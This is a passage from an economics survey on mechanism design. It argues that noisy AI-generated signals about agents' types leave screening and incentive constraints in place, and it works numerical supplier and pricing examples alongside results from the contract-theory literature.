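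The paper's benchmark, in which both sides know the correlation, has the same structure as the supplier problem. The high-risk type gets full coverage and the low-risk type gets less. The high-risk type's rent is the low-risk type's coverage multiplied by the difference between the two types' expected losses. Suppose the types are equally common and full insurance creates a surplus of 5 per customer. Under the paper's formulas, a difference of 2 in expected loss gives the low-risk type 80% coverage and the insurer an average profit of 4.1. A difference of 1 gives 90% coverage and a profit of about 4.5. The insurer offers everyone the same contract and keeps the full 5 only when the difference is zero.

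The insurer can drop the menu of contracts where the customer's private information has no bearing on risk. When only the insurer knows the correlation between lifestyle and risk, its best policy is to stay vague over one range of correlations, so that customers cannot tell whether their lifestyle raises or lowers their risk, and to disclose the correlation outside that range. Where it discloses, it offers separating contracts under the usual incentive constraints. Even an insurer with a perfect statistical model therefore still screens, because the model describes the population and does not reveal an individual customer's lifestyle.

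Predictions about pricing come closer to Zhang and Zhang's claim. In *The Political Economy of Widespread Algorithmic Retail Price Discrimination*, Ecer (2026) expects sellers' algorithms to set prices close to the most that each buyer would pay, and concentrates on the case in which the price equals that maximum. The article is about how such prices would affect incomes, consumption and politics, so Ecer assumes that sellers can charge them. Ecer also limits the argument to markets where the seller has some power over price and buyers cannot resell to one another.

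*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) makes the parallel argument about hidden actions and states its conditions more carefully. In the paper, the agent chooses which AI model will do a job, and the principal can pay to inspect. If inspection is affordable and reveals the agent's choice, the principal inspects and moral hazard disappears. Otherwise, the agent's payoff falls steadily as the principal uses a larger and more informative set of tests. The paper thus distinguishes a signal that reveals the hidden fact from one that only gives better evidence of it.

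Knowledge can also pass to the principal directly, without any estimate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, study a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. As long as only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the two sides together do better if managers own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to invest in that knowledge. AI can put the knowledge into databases and models that headquarters can own. The benefits of coordination then favour central ownership, provided that a manager could achieve little alone. The model is about who should own assets. In it, as in step 3 of Zhang and Zhang's proof, there is no noisy stage, so local knowledge either moves to headquarters or does not.

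### Whether the principal may make individual offers

Even a principal that knew every agent's type could act on that knowledge only if the law allowed it, and economists disagree about what the law allows. *Learning to Price with Persuasion* (2026) studies a seller that knows more than its buyers about how well each product suits them. The paper still has the seller post a public menu, on the ground that regulations rule out explicit price discrimination in most markets. Ecer finds no clear legal ban on charging retail consumers different prices, but notes a New York rule, which a federal court upheld in October 2025, that requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

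If the law requires a public menu, better technology may make menus longer. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) finds that when a seller offers several varieties of a product, the best menu contains infinitely many options for almost any distribution of tastes. Simple schemes such as a fixed fee plus a price per unit cannot match it. A seller with better tools could use the menu to divide its customers more finely without setting personal prices.

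### Cautious views from insurance, lending and education

Writers on particular markets mostly expect AI to reduce the need for older safeguards without removing them. According to the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *How far can digital innovation improve credit to small firms* (2025), better use of data could reduce lenders' need for collateral, but technology companies still supply only a small share of credit to small firms. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (2025), also from the Bank, treats AI's analysis of hard data as compatible with the softer information that banks gather in other ways.

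Insurers can face adverse selection even when prediction works. In *Risk Design*, Chan (2026) considers insurers that use prediction to prevent illness as well as to set premiums. The best prevention package may attract the people most likely to need it. Competing insurers may then have to weaken the package, subsidise high-risk customers or give up on separating the types.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, doubts that signals will keep getting more precise. In the Australian Treasury lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), Leigh argued that AI weakens many of the signals on which economists rely. A polished essay is no longer evidence that a student understands the subject when a language model can write it. An employer's AI system that estimates ability from essays, application letters or grades would then rely on evidence that other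 AI systems have made less informative.

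## The case that incentive constraints remain at every level of noise

Suppose AI signals keep getting more precise, but some error always remains. The principal sees the signal before making its offer. No court can observe the signal, perhaps because it is a score from the principal's own software, so the contract cannot make payment depend on it. The next section covers signals that a court can observe, which allow quite different contracts.

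Under these conditions the signal changes only the principal's beliefs. The best offer is still a second-best menu, designed for the updated beliefs, and a principal that ignores the incentive constraints earns less than one that respects them. The size of the loss depends mainly on whether the possible types are few and far apart or close together.

### A new menu after each label

In the supplier example, with unit costs of 2 or 4, the best quantity for the high-cost supplier is 6 − 2 × odds, where the odds are those of a low cost. A label with an accuracy of 0.75 turns even odds into 3 or 1/3, so the buyer needs two menus:

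- After a "high cost" label, the high-cost contract is 5.33 units for 21.33, which just covers the cost. The low-cost contract is 8 units for 26.67, of which 10.67 is rent.
- After a "low cost" label, the high-cost quantity is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0. The buyer offers only 8 units for 16.

The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies. The last two columns compare the buyer's average earnings from these menus with its earnings from a single first-best contract for the labelled type, either 8 units for 16 or 6 units for 24.

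| Accuracy | High-cost quantity after a "low cost" label | High-cost quantity after a "high cost" label | Earnings with the best menus | Earnings with one first-best contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4.67 | 20.17 | 18.6 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 5.33 | 21.33 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5.78 | 23.51 | 23.4 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 5.98 | 24.85 | 24.84 |

At an accuracy of 0.5 the label carries no information, so the buyer offers the same menu as it would without one. Raising the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the buyer's earnings by 0.17, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases them by 1.34. Weak labels add little because they move the high-cost quantity only slightly away from 4, and small changes around the best quantity hardly affect earnings.

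Mislabeling a low-cost supplier and mislabeling a high-cost one affect the contract differently. Suppose one system correctly labels 60% of low-cost suppliers and 80% of high-cost ones, and another has these rates reversed. If the two types are equally common, both systems are right 70% of the time. A low-cost supplier is three times as likely as a high-cost one to get a "low cost" label from the first system (60% against 20%), but only twice as likely to get one from the second (80% against 40%). With even prior odds, the buyer offers the high-cost supplier nothing after a "low cost" label from the first system, and 2 units after one from the second.

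### Why a wrong label shuts out the high-cost supplier

At an accuracy of 0.75 or more, a high-cost supplier with a "low cost" label gets no contract that it can accept. At 0.75, the buyer expects 25 of every 100 suppliers with that label to have high costs. A contract for a single unit at a price of 4 would earn the buyer 5.5 from each of them, or 137.5 in all. But each of the 75 low-cost suppliers could then make 2 by taking that contract, so the buyer would have to pay each of them 2 more for 8 units to keep them from switching. This extra rent would total 150, which is more than the buyer would earn from the high-cost suppliers, even with a contract for only one unit.

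The buyer learns nothing if the supplier says the software has made a mistake, because a low-cost supplier would gain by saying the same. Refusing the contract does show that the supplier has high costs, because only high-cost suppliers refuse 8 units for 16. But the buyer has to stand by its first offer and lose the trade, since low-cost suppliers would also refuse if they expected a better second offer.

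The single contract is the solution to the screening problem at these odds, because the incentive constraint makes a second contract too expensive. An observer could mistake the buyer for one that has dropped the incentive constraints, since it makes one offer, with no menu and no rent, and a buyer who fully trusted the label would make the same offer.

### What ignoring the constraints costs

Once accuracy reaches 0.75, the two buyers in the table differ only after a "high cost" label. The buyer that trusts the label earns 18 from every supplier labeled "high cost", including low-cost suppliers labeled wrongly.

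After a "high cost" label, a buyer that respects the incentive constraints adds a contract for 8 units for 28, which low-cost suppliers are just willing to take and which earns the buyer 20 instead of 18. It also slightly reduces the high-cost quantity to lower the rent it pays. At an accuracy of 0.9, one supplier in ten with this label has low costs, so the extra contract raises the buyer's average earnings from 18 to 18.2, and the smaller quantity raises them to 18.22. Earnings after a "low cost" label don't change, so the average gain across both labels is 0.11.

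When the label's accuracy a is at least 0.75, ignoring the incentive constraints costs (1 − a)/a, the odds against the label being right. This cost is 0.33 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 0.01 at 0.99. It stays above zero as long as the label is sometimes wrong, but as accuracy rises it soon falls below the cost of drafting a second contract.

Even the best menus earn less than the first-best of 25. At an accuracy of 0.99, a buyer that trusts its label earns 0.16 less than the first-best, and the best menus recover only 0.01 of that loss. When labels are accurate, most of the loss from hidden information remains under any menu, because it comes from suppliers the buyer has misjudged and must either lose or overpay.

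Whether a menu beats a single contract can also depend on when the agent signs. *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection* (Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang, 2026) studies an agent with one of two cost types, output that fluctuates over time, and effort that the principal cannot see. If each type must be willing to accept, a menu does at least as well as a single contract. If the agent signs before learning its own type, a single contract only has to be acceptable on average, and can then beat the menu. The paper's numerical results show the same ordering.

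The two-type example makes trusting the label look better than it should, because costs of 2 and 4 are easy to tell apart. Suppose the AI estimates the cost with a normal error, and the buyer assumes the true cost is whichever of the two is nearer the estimate. The buyer is right 84% of the time if the error has a standard deviation of 1, 97.7% if it is 0.5, and 99.997% if it is 0.25. Its shortfall from the first-best drops from 2.5 to 0.36 and then to 0.0005. Telling apart costs of 2.9 and 3.1 with the same accuracy would require a standard deviation one-tenth as large. When cost can take any value in a range, some types are always too close together for the signal to separate.

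### Pricing at the estimate

The simplest case with a continuous type is a seller with one item, which costs nothing to supply, and a buyer whose value for the item is hidden. A menu of prices doesn't help the seller, because every buyer who wants the item picks the lowest price. The incentive constraint therefore reduces the seller's problem to choosing one price.

Suppose that after seeing the AI's signal, the seller believes that the buyer's value is normally distributed with a mean of 100. If the seller treats this estimate as the truth and charges 100, the buyer accepts only if the value is at least 100, which happens half of the time, so the seller earns 50 on average. This holds whether the posterior standard deviation is 20, 1 or 0.001. A better signal makes the seller's errors smaller, but the estimate is still too high half of the time, and a price even a cent too high loses the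 sale. If the signal had no error, the buyer would always accept and the seller would earn 100.

Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Revenue Optimization with Approximate Bid Predictions*, warn that a seller who uses predicted bids as minimum prices in advertising auctions can earn nothing in half of the cases, even if the average prediction error is very small. This happens when the system is as likely to overpredict a bid slightly as to underpredict it. Lobel and colleagues prove a similar result for AI predictions that are sometimes hallucinations. A pricing rule that is best when the non-hallucinated predictions are exact loses a sizeable amount of revenue when they contain any noise, and the loss does not vanish as the noise goes to zero.

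The seller therefore has to price below its estimate. Write the price as 100 − tσ, where σ is the posterior standard deviation and t is the discount measured in standard deviations. The buyer accepts with probability Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the seller earns (100 − tσ) × Φ(t). A slightly larger t has two effects:

- The seller gives up σ per unit of t on every sale it would have made anyway, which costs σΦ(t).
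- It gains some extra buyers, in proportion to the normal density φ(t), and each of them pays the full price. This adds (100 − tσ)φ(t).

The best discount makes the two equal. When σ is small, almost everyone buys and the price is close to 100, so the condition is roughly φ(t) = σ/100. The normal density is about 0.4 × e^(−t²/2), and solving for t gives

t ≈ √(2 ln(40/σ))

The table gives the exact solutions.

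| Posterior standard deviation | Best price | Discount in standard deviations | Chance of losing the sale | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78.2 | 1.09 | 14% | 67.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 88.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 2.71 | 0.3% | 97.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.65 | 3.46 | 0.03% | 99.6 |

The formula gives discounts of 1.18, 2.04, 2.72 and 3.46 standard deviations, so it is slightly too conservative when the signal is poor and accurate when the signal is good.

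A buyer of parts faces the same problem in reverse. If a part is worth 200 to the buyer, and the buyer estimates the supplier's cost at 100, an offer of 100 fails half the time. For the first three standard deviations in the table, the best offers are about 122, 110 and 103.

### How the discount shrinks

The discount falls with the standard deviation, but more slowly. From the first row to the third, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 20 and the discount by a factor of 8, from 21.8 to 2.7. From the third row to the fourth, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 10 and the discount by a factor of about 8.

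The simple rule of always taking off two standard deviations loses 2.3% of sales at every level of precision, so the seller's earnings approach 97.7 instead of 100. For the share of lost sales to keep falling, the seller must take off more standard deviations as the standard deviation shrinks.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) prove this in *Multidimensional Screening with Precise Seller Information* for a seller with n pieces of data about a buyer, such as past purchases of similar goods. The posterior standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√n, and the best discount approaches the standard deviation times √(ln n). Going from 100 pieces of data to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation to a tenth, but the discount only to a seventh. The seller can apply the rule without knowing the prior, because with this much data the prior hardly affects the estimate.

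They also show that, as data accumulate, nearly all of the shortfall from the first-best comes from the discount rather than from lost sales. In the table above, lost sales account for a third of the shortfall when the standard deviation is 20, a sixth when it is 5 and a ninth when it is 1. This happens because the normal distribution has thin tails. Once the discount exceeds two or three standard deviations, increasing it slightly removes most of the remaining risk of losing the sale.

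For the same reason, setting the discount too low is a worse mistake than setting it too high. With a standard deviation of 1, the best discount is 2.7 and earns 97. Halving it earns 90, and doubling it earns 94.6. A seller that is unsure how precise its AI system is should assume it is less precise than advertised.

Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii drop the assumption that the AI's errors have thin tails. They scale bids to lie between 0 and 1 and assume only that the predictions have a mean squared error of η². Their simplest rule sets the price η^(2/3) below the prediction, which balances two losses. A discount of d costs the seller at most d. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction η²/d² of bids lie more than d from their predictions, and each lost sale costs at most 1, so lost sales cost at most η²/d² on average. Setting d = η^(2/3) makes both bounds equal to η^(2/3).

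With a typical error of 0.01, this discount is 0.046, against 0.027 when the errors are normal. The ratio between the two grows as the error shrinks. At an error of 0.001, the discounts are 0.01 and 0.0035. No rule can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than this for every distribution of bids. A seller with records of past bids can be somewhat less cautious. Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii propose grouping past auctions with similar predictions and using, for each group, the price that would have earned the most.

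Lobel and colleagues derive a discount of σ√(2 ln(b/σ)), where b is the highest possible value. It has the same form as the formula above, and the seller applies it only to signals that the noise-free rule would follow. In simulations where 30% of predictions were hallucinations, setting the price equal to those signals lost substantial revenue even when the noise was tiny. With a discount fitted to the noise, revenue came within 10 to 15% of the best possible.

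All of these losses shrink in proportion to the standard deviation or more slowly. Frick and colleagues trace this to the sudden drop in the seller's earnings when the price exceeds the buyer's value and the buyer refuses. If a price slightly too high cost the seller only slightly more than one slightly too low, the loss would instead be proportional to the variance, and cutting the standard deviation to a tenth would cut the loss to a hundredth.

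### When a menu adds little

A seller with several goods has more to gain from a menu, because it can offer bundles, single items and lotteries over them. Frick and colleagues ask how much of this variety is still worth offering when the seller has precise data. They keep the incentive constraints at every level of precision and rule out payments that depend on the data.

They answer that a single price for the whole bundle does almost as well as the best menu. The shortfall from the first-best shrinks at the same rate under both. With enough data, a seller earns more from a single bundle price and 1% more data than from the best menu without the extra data. The data need not be very precise. In their numerical example with two goods, the bundle price earned nearly as much as an upper limit on what any menu could earn, even when both were still below 70% of the first-best.

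Selling the goods separately earns less because the seller must set a larger total discount below the estimated values. Suppose the seller estimates that a buyer values each of two goods at 100, with a standard deviation of 5 and independent errors. Separate prices of 90 earn 88 each, or 176 in total. The errors partly cancel in the sum, so the value of the bundle has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 7.1, rather than the 10 that would result if the errors were perfectly correlated. The best bundle price is about 185, and it earns 182. As data accumulate, the shortfall under separate prices settles at about 1.4 times the shortfall under the bundle price, and a seller using separate prices would need twice as much data to match the bundle's shortfall.

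This supports part of the claim that precise signals replace screening. A seller with very good data gains little from an elaborate menu. But the seller still has to leave the buyer a discount, because it cannot make buyers with slightly different values pay different prices. This discount is larger than the error in a typical estimate.

These results assume that all the goods are worth selling. If some cost more to supply than the buyer would pay, the seller should leave them out, but a single take-it-or-leave-it bundle of the rest still does almost as well as the best menu.

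### What a principal buys when precision is costly

Data, computing power and analysts cost money, so a principal also decides how precise its signal should be. A principal that weighs the cost against the benefit will usually choose a signal that leaves some uncertainty about the agent's type, and will therefore still face incentive constraints.

Tekdir's *Third Degree Price Discrimination Under Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) models a seller that pays for information, sorts its customers into segments and sets one price for each. The information costs a number k times the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The seller never needs more segments than there are types of customer.

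In a market where 60% of customers value the product at $2 and the rest at $1, a seller without information charges everyone $2 and earns $1.20 per customer, more than the $1 it would earn by charging $1. Tekdir's conditions for the best segmentation give the following results.

| Cost of information (k) | Share of customers offered $1 | $2 customers among those offered $1 | $2 customers among those offered $2 |
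|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 28% | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 9% | 38% | 62% |
| 2.47 or more | 0% | none offered $1 | 60% |

The seller separates the customers perfectly only if information is free. At any positive cost, both segments contain both types, because going from near-certainty to certainty costs the seller more than it earns. Some $2 customers therefore pay $1, and some $1 customers face a price of $2 and do not buy. Tekdir finds that customers as a group do best in such a market when the cost of information is intermediate, since they gain nothing when it is free or too expensive to buy.

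Information about some agents is also worth more than information about others. In the supplier example, a label with an accuracy of 0.9 raises the buyer's earnings by 3.5 when low and high costs are equally likely. If 95% of suppliers have low costs, the label adds only 0.07, because the buyer would offer 8 units for 16 anyway and the label rarely changes that offer. If 5% have low costs, it adds 0.04. A buyer that pays for each estimate should buy them for the suppliers it is least sure about.

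Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Screening*, reach a similar conclusion in a model with different timing. The buyer first reports how much it values an item. The seller then decides whether to run a test, such as a credit check, and uses the result to decide whether to supply the item and, unlike in the cases above, what to charge. Incentive constraints are still central, and the seller tests a buyer who reports a given value in order to deter buyers with slightly higher values from making the same report.

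The seller investigates most closely around the value at which a sale is barely worthwhile. It sells to buyers with the highest values at a posted price without testing them, because a buyer who reports the top value is not imitating a lower type. As information becomes more expensive, the range of reports that lead to a test narrows, and in the limit the seller runs no tests. The best policy without tests excludes every buyer below a sharp threshold, whereas testing gives each buyer near the threshold some chance of getting the item.

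The best test has at most three possible results, however many types of buyer there are. After the test, the seller decides whether to supply and how much to charge. Each decision changes at one level of evidence, so the two levels divide the evidence into three ranges. A more detailed result would cost more without changing either decision. If the seller also chose the quality of the item, there could be four results.

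The second decision exists because of limited liability, which in this model keeps the payment between zero and a fixed maximum. Without those limits, the decision to supply would determine the price, and the test would need only two results. Sun and Zhang note that automated loan systems, which approve, refer or decline an application, fit the three-result pattern.

They also assume that a test ruling out a type with certainty is infinitely expensive. The seller in their model therefore always acts on evidence that could be wrong, and the seller tests more buyers as evidence becomes cheaper.

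## The case that a weak signal is enough if payment can depend on it

So far the buyer has seen the AI's label, an estimate of the supplier's cost, before making its offer. Suppose instead that the buyer offers its menu first, the supplier chooses a contract, and the label arrives afterwards. If the label is verifiable, meaning that a court can observe it, the contract can make the payment depend on both the supplier's choice and the label. The buyer in the two-type example can then earn the first-best average of 25, even if the label is right only 51% of the time.

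### A contract with a bet attached

The buyer starts from the two first-best contracts, 8 units for 16 and 6 units for 24. If the buyer offers both as a menu, a low-cost supplier gains 12 by taking the 6-unit contract. The buyer therefore adds a bonus to the 24 if the label is "high cost" and charges a penalty if it is "low cost". The 8-unit contract stays the same.

If the label has accuracy a, the bet has to meet two conditions:

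- A high-cost supplier breaks even on it: a × bonus = (1 − a) × penalty.
- A low-cost supplier, who wins the bonus only when the label is wrong, loses 12 on it: a × penalty − (1 − a) × bonus = 12.

Solving the pair gives a bonus of 12(1 − a)/(2a − 1) and a penalty of 12a/(2a − 1).

| Accuracy | Bonus | Penalty | Payment after a "high cost" label | Payment after a "low cost" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
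| 0.51 | 294 | 306 | 318 | −282 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 36 | 48 | −12 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 12.12 | 24.12 | 11.88 |

In every row both types break even on average, both make their efficient quantities, and the buyer earns 25. Precision affects only the size of the bet. As accuracy rises, the penalty falls quickly at first but never below 12, because it has to cancel the gain from pretending even when the label is always right. At an accuracy of 0.5 the formula breaks down, since both types face the same odds and no bet can separate them.

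The incentive constraint still applies. Without the bet, the low-cost supplier would take the 6-unit contract and keep 12. The bet has an expected value of zero to the high-cost supplier and −12 to the low-cost one, so the low-cost supplier expects zero from either contract. If the bet were one tenth larger, the low-cost supplier would expect to lose 1.2 by pretending to be high-cost, while the honest high-cost supplier would still break even. The second-best menu met the same constraint by paying the low-cost supplier a rent of 8 and ordering 4 units from the high-cost supplier instead of 6. The bet requires neither the rent nor the smaller order.

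### The theorem and its conditions

Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, proved the general result for a buyer and a risk-neutral seller with hidden costs. The buyer can achieve the first-best if the signal has at least as many dimensions as the seller's type. The buyer can also achieve it if some value of the signal becomes more likely as cost rises and the probability of that value is a more concave function of the type than the cost is.

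An example with three types shows what the second condition does. Suppose unit costs are 2, 3 or 4, so the middle supplier should make 7 units, and the label still has two values. A supplier with a cost of 2 gains 7 by taking the middle contract, and one with a cost of 4 loses 7. Let Z be the bonus plus the penalty in that contract. The bet is worth less to the lowest-cost supplier than to the middle one, and more to the highest-cost supplier. In each case the difference is Z times the gap between that supplier's chance of a "high cost" label and the middle supplier's.

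Suppose the three types get a "high cost" label 20%, 60% and 80% of the time. Z must be at least 7/0.4 = 17.5 to deter the cheapest supplier and at most 7/0.2 = 35 to keep the most expensive one away, so a Z of 25 works. If the probabilities are instead 20%, 40% and 80%, Z must be at least 35 and at most 17.5, which is impossible. A label with a third value would usually solve the problem.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean reached a similar conclusion for a seller's screening problem in 1985, and in 1988 they extended it to auctions, where the other bidders' reports serve as the signal. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon set out the argument in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019). Each type has its own beliefs about which signal will come. The argument requires that no type's beliefs be a weighted average of the other types' beliefs, a condition called convex independence. The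 principal can then offer each type a bet that has zero expected cost to that type and a positive expected cost to all others, and scale it up until that cost outweighs anything the others could gain by imitation. The correlation between type and signal can be arbitrarily small. When the signal has at least as many values as there are types, almost all beliefs satisfy the condition.

Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the result to a continuous range of types in 1992. Under a similar condition, a finite menu can hold every agent's rent below any positive limit the principal chooses, however small. Lopomo and colleagues show that the principal cannot always extract the entire rent, even with an infinite menu.

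### Paying whatever the AI estimates

If the estimate is the true unit cost plus an error with mean zero, a simple contract can pay every type of supplier its own cost on average, however large the error. The buyer agrees to pay the quantity times the estimate, and the supplier signs before anyone knows the estimate. A supplier with a unit cost of 100 who makes 10 units then receives 1,000 on average.

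*On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting* (Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort, 2026) gives a formula for the bet that covers many kinds of signal. The agent gains when the signal fits the reported cost and pays when it points to a lower one. The stakes are inversely proportional to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much a signal reveals about an unknown quantity. When the signal's errors are normally distributed, the formula reduces to paying the estimate.

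A buyer can earn much more from a signal that arrives after signing than from an early one. In the earlier pricing example, a buyer who valued a part at 200 and put the cost at 100, with a standard deviation of 20, did best by offering about 122 and earned 67 on average. If another estimate, however imprecise, arrives after the supplier signs, and the contract sets the payment equal to that estimate, the buyer earns 100 on average and always gets the part.

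This contract leaves each supplier indifferent between all quantities. The buyer can make the efficient quantity strictly best by adding a small reward for honesty. The quantity a supplier chooses implies a unit cost, the one at which that quantity would be efficient. The reward is k × (σ² − d²), where σ² is the error variance, d is the gap between the implied cost and the AI's estimate, and k is any positive number. On average, the reward is zero if the supplier picks the efficient quantity and negative otherwise.

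Rewards of this kind, known as scoring rules, are commonly used to get honest forecasts, but they are not enough to remove rents by themselves. *Elicitability* (2025) reports McAfee and Reny's argument that taking the whole surplus requires a much stronger property than a strict preference for telling the truth. In the contract above, the payment of the estimate removes the rent, and the scoring rule only determines the quantity.

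### What Zhang and Zhang's assumptions already allow

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the payment depends on the AI's signals and can be negative. The participation constraint has to hold only on average over the errors, and both parties are risk-neutral and know the error variances. Riordan and Sappington's result rests on these same conditions, so the model should reach the first-best even if the noise does not shrink to zero.

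Noisy estimates are enough, at least in simple cases. Suppose effort e costs the agent γe²/2, where γ depends on the agent's type. The AI produces an estimate g of γ and an estimate x of e, with independent errors that average zero, and the error in x has variance v. If the principal pays g(x² − v)/2, the payment averages γe²/2 because x² averages e² + v. The average payment therefore equals the agent's cost for every type and level of effort. The principal can steer effort with a second payment term, built like the scoring rule above, if the efficient effort is a simple function of γ, such as a linear one.

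When payment depends on the signal, the agent earns no rent and works efficiently with errors of any known size. Smaller errors only make the payment less volatile. In Zhang and Zhang's separation proof, the principal instead tailors contracts to an estimate it already holds, so the incentive constraints become costly again as soon as the error is positive.

### Why the later signal does better

*The Impact of Verifiability on Contracts* (Gode and Singh, 2000) compares getting the signal before and after the agent signs. If the principal investigates before offering contracts, the agent can infer the signal from the offer, so the participation and incentive constraints must hold for each value of the signal. If the signal comes after the agent has signed, the constraints need to hold only on average across those values, and the two types weight the values differently because each type has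 its own probabilities of producing them.

A principal who can wait for the signal before fixing the quantity never does worse by asking the agent first. It can write the early-signal menus into a single contract. At an accuracy of 0.75, for example, the supplier would choose between two packages:

- 8 units, for 16 after a "low cost" label or 26.67 after a "high cost" one
- nothing after a "low cost" label, or 5.33 units for 21.33 after a "high cost" one

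This reproduces the buyer's 21.33 from the early label, and adding a bet can only improve on it.

Gode and Singh conclude that a principal may prefer a noisy signal that a court can observe to a more accurate one that it cannot. In the supplier example, the buyer earns 25 with a verifiable label that is 0.6 accurate, and 24.85 with a private label that is 0.99 accurate and that the buyer sees before making the offer. But the buyer can earn 25 only if the supplier is able to lose 36 on an order worth 24.

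### Suppliers who can lose only so much

Limited liability is the most obvious obstacle. If a supplier can lose at most L, the penalty formula implies that the buyer needs a label with accuracy a of at least L/(2L − 12) to reach the first-best. The required accuracy is 0.6 when L is 36, 0.67 when L is 24 (a loss equivalent to working for nothing), 0.75 when L is 18 and 0.9 when L is 13.5. If L is less than 12, even a perfect label is not enough, because a low-cost supplier risks less than it gains by pretending to have high costs.

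The buyer can still use a smaller bet. A bet with a penalty of L cancels L(2a − 1)/a of the supplier's gain from pretending, and the buyer either pays the rest as rent or reduces it by ordering less. The table gives the buyer's average earnings under the best contract when the supplier produces before the label arrives.

| Accuracy | Label seen before the offer | Late label, loss of at most 5 | Late label, loss of at most 10 | Late label, loss of at most 15 |
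|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20.17 | 20.83 | 21.67 | 22.50 |
| 0.75 | 21.33 | 21.67 | 23.33 | 24.75 |
| 0.9 | 23.51 | 22.22 | 24.40 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 24.85 | 22.47 | 24.72 | 25 |

When labels are weak, the buyer does better by making payment depend on a late label, even if the supplier can lose at most 5. When labels are accurate and the supplier can lose only a little, an early label is better because it lets the buyer adjust the quantity as well as the payment. Gode and Singh find that the later signal is better even with bounded penalties, but in their model the agent produces after the signal arrives.

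In the extreme case, a rule ensures that the agent never loses after the fact. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that a seller then generally cannot take the full surplus. It also cites a proof that, even under this rule, keeping signals private can raise a seller's revenue by an arbitrarily large factor.

With more than two types, the shape of the bet matters too. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, describe the standard bet, which rewards one value of the signal and punishes all the others equally. Earlier work had shown that this bet minimizes the largest penalty when the buyer only has to deter each type from imitating its nearest neighbours. But a middle type's contract can attract suppliers on both sides, as in the three-type example. A bet with three levels of profit then works for a wider range of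 costs, provided the supplier can bear somewhat larger losses. In the 2018 version, they find that a more informative signal widens the range of cost functions for which the first-best is possible.

The maximum loss can depend on the contract. *Endogenous Punishments in Agency with Verifiable Ex Post Information* (Kessler, Lülfesmann and Schmitz, 2005) studies an agent with limited wealth whose maximum loss varies with the volume of trade. A supplier that can at worst forfeit its payment has more to lose on a large order, so the buyer has a reason to order more. A customer with a fixed budget has more left to lose after a small purchase, so the seller has a reason to sell less. The paper proves that better information can worsen the distortion, and this is one way it can happen.

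The signal can also raise the agent's rent. Suppose two thirds of suppliers have low costs and the worst penalty is to forfeit the payment. Without a label, the buyer orders 2 units from a high-cost supplier, and a low-cost supplier earns a rent of 4. With a late label of accuracy 0.55, the buyer's best order from a high-cost supplier rises to about 3.5 units. Making payment depend on the label removes about a third of what a low-cost supplier gains per unit by pretending to have high costs, but the larger order more than offsets this, and the rent rises to 4.4.

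### Suppliers who dislike risk

A risk-averse supplier wants extra pay for taking the bet, so the buyer cannot reach the first-best. Suppose a supplier asks for 1 more for every 100 of variance in its payment. When the signal's accuracy is 0.9, the full bet costs the buyer a premium of about 0.2 on each high-cost contract, and the buyer earns 24.9 on average. At 0.75 the premium is about 1.1 and the buyer's average earnings are 24.5. At 0.6 the premium is about 8.6 and average earnings are 20.7. At 0.51 the premium would be about 900, and the buyer would do better with a tiny bet or none.

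Gode and Singh prove that the agent's risk aversion doesn't reverse the ranking of the two timings, because a late signal can also remove risk. In the package contract above, the low-cost supplier receives 16 three quarters of the time and 26.67 the rest of the time. The buyer can instead pay the average, a fixed 18.67, without changing the supplier's incentives. Since the supplier prefers a certain sum, the buyer can pay slightly less than 18.67.

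### Disagreement about the accuracy

The bet also requires both sides to agree on the label's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.6, a high-cost supplier wins 24 or loses 36. If it thinks the accuracy is 0.58, it expects to lose 1.2 and refuses. When the stated accuracy is 0.9, the same disagreement of two percentage points gives it an expected loss of only 0.3.

A cautious buyer can design the bet for the lowest plausible accuracy. If that is 0.55, the bonus is 54 and the penalty 66, and low-cost suppliers don't gain by pretending to be high-cost at that accuracy or any higher one. But if the true accuracy is 0.6, high-cost suppliers earn 6 on average and the buyer's earnings fall to 22. If the lowest plausible accuracy were 0.51 and the true accuracy 0.56, high-cost suppliers would earn 30 on average and the buyer would earn 10, half of what it earns without a label.

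Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, analyse a principal who knows only a set of possible beliefs for each type. In their leading example, each belief mixes a known belief, with weight 1 − ε, and an arbitrary one, with weight ε. Full extraction is possible when ε is small but not when it is large. For the two-valued label with accuracy a, it fails once ε reaches (2a − 1)/(2a), which is 2% when a is 0.51, 17% when a is 0.6 and 44% when a is 0.9. If the beliefs of different types overlap enough, the principal can offer only a single contract, and in some cases the best one is a fixed payment. Lopomo and colleagues list collusion and competition among the other known reasons why full extraction fails. They regard the original theorems as a puzzle because the theorems imply that private information is usually worth nothing to the person who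 has it.

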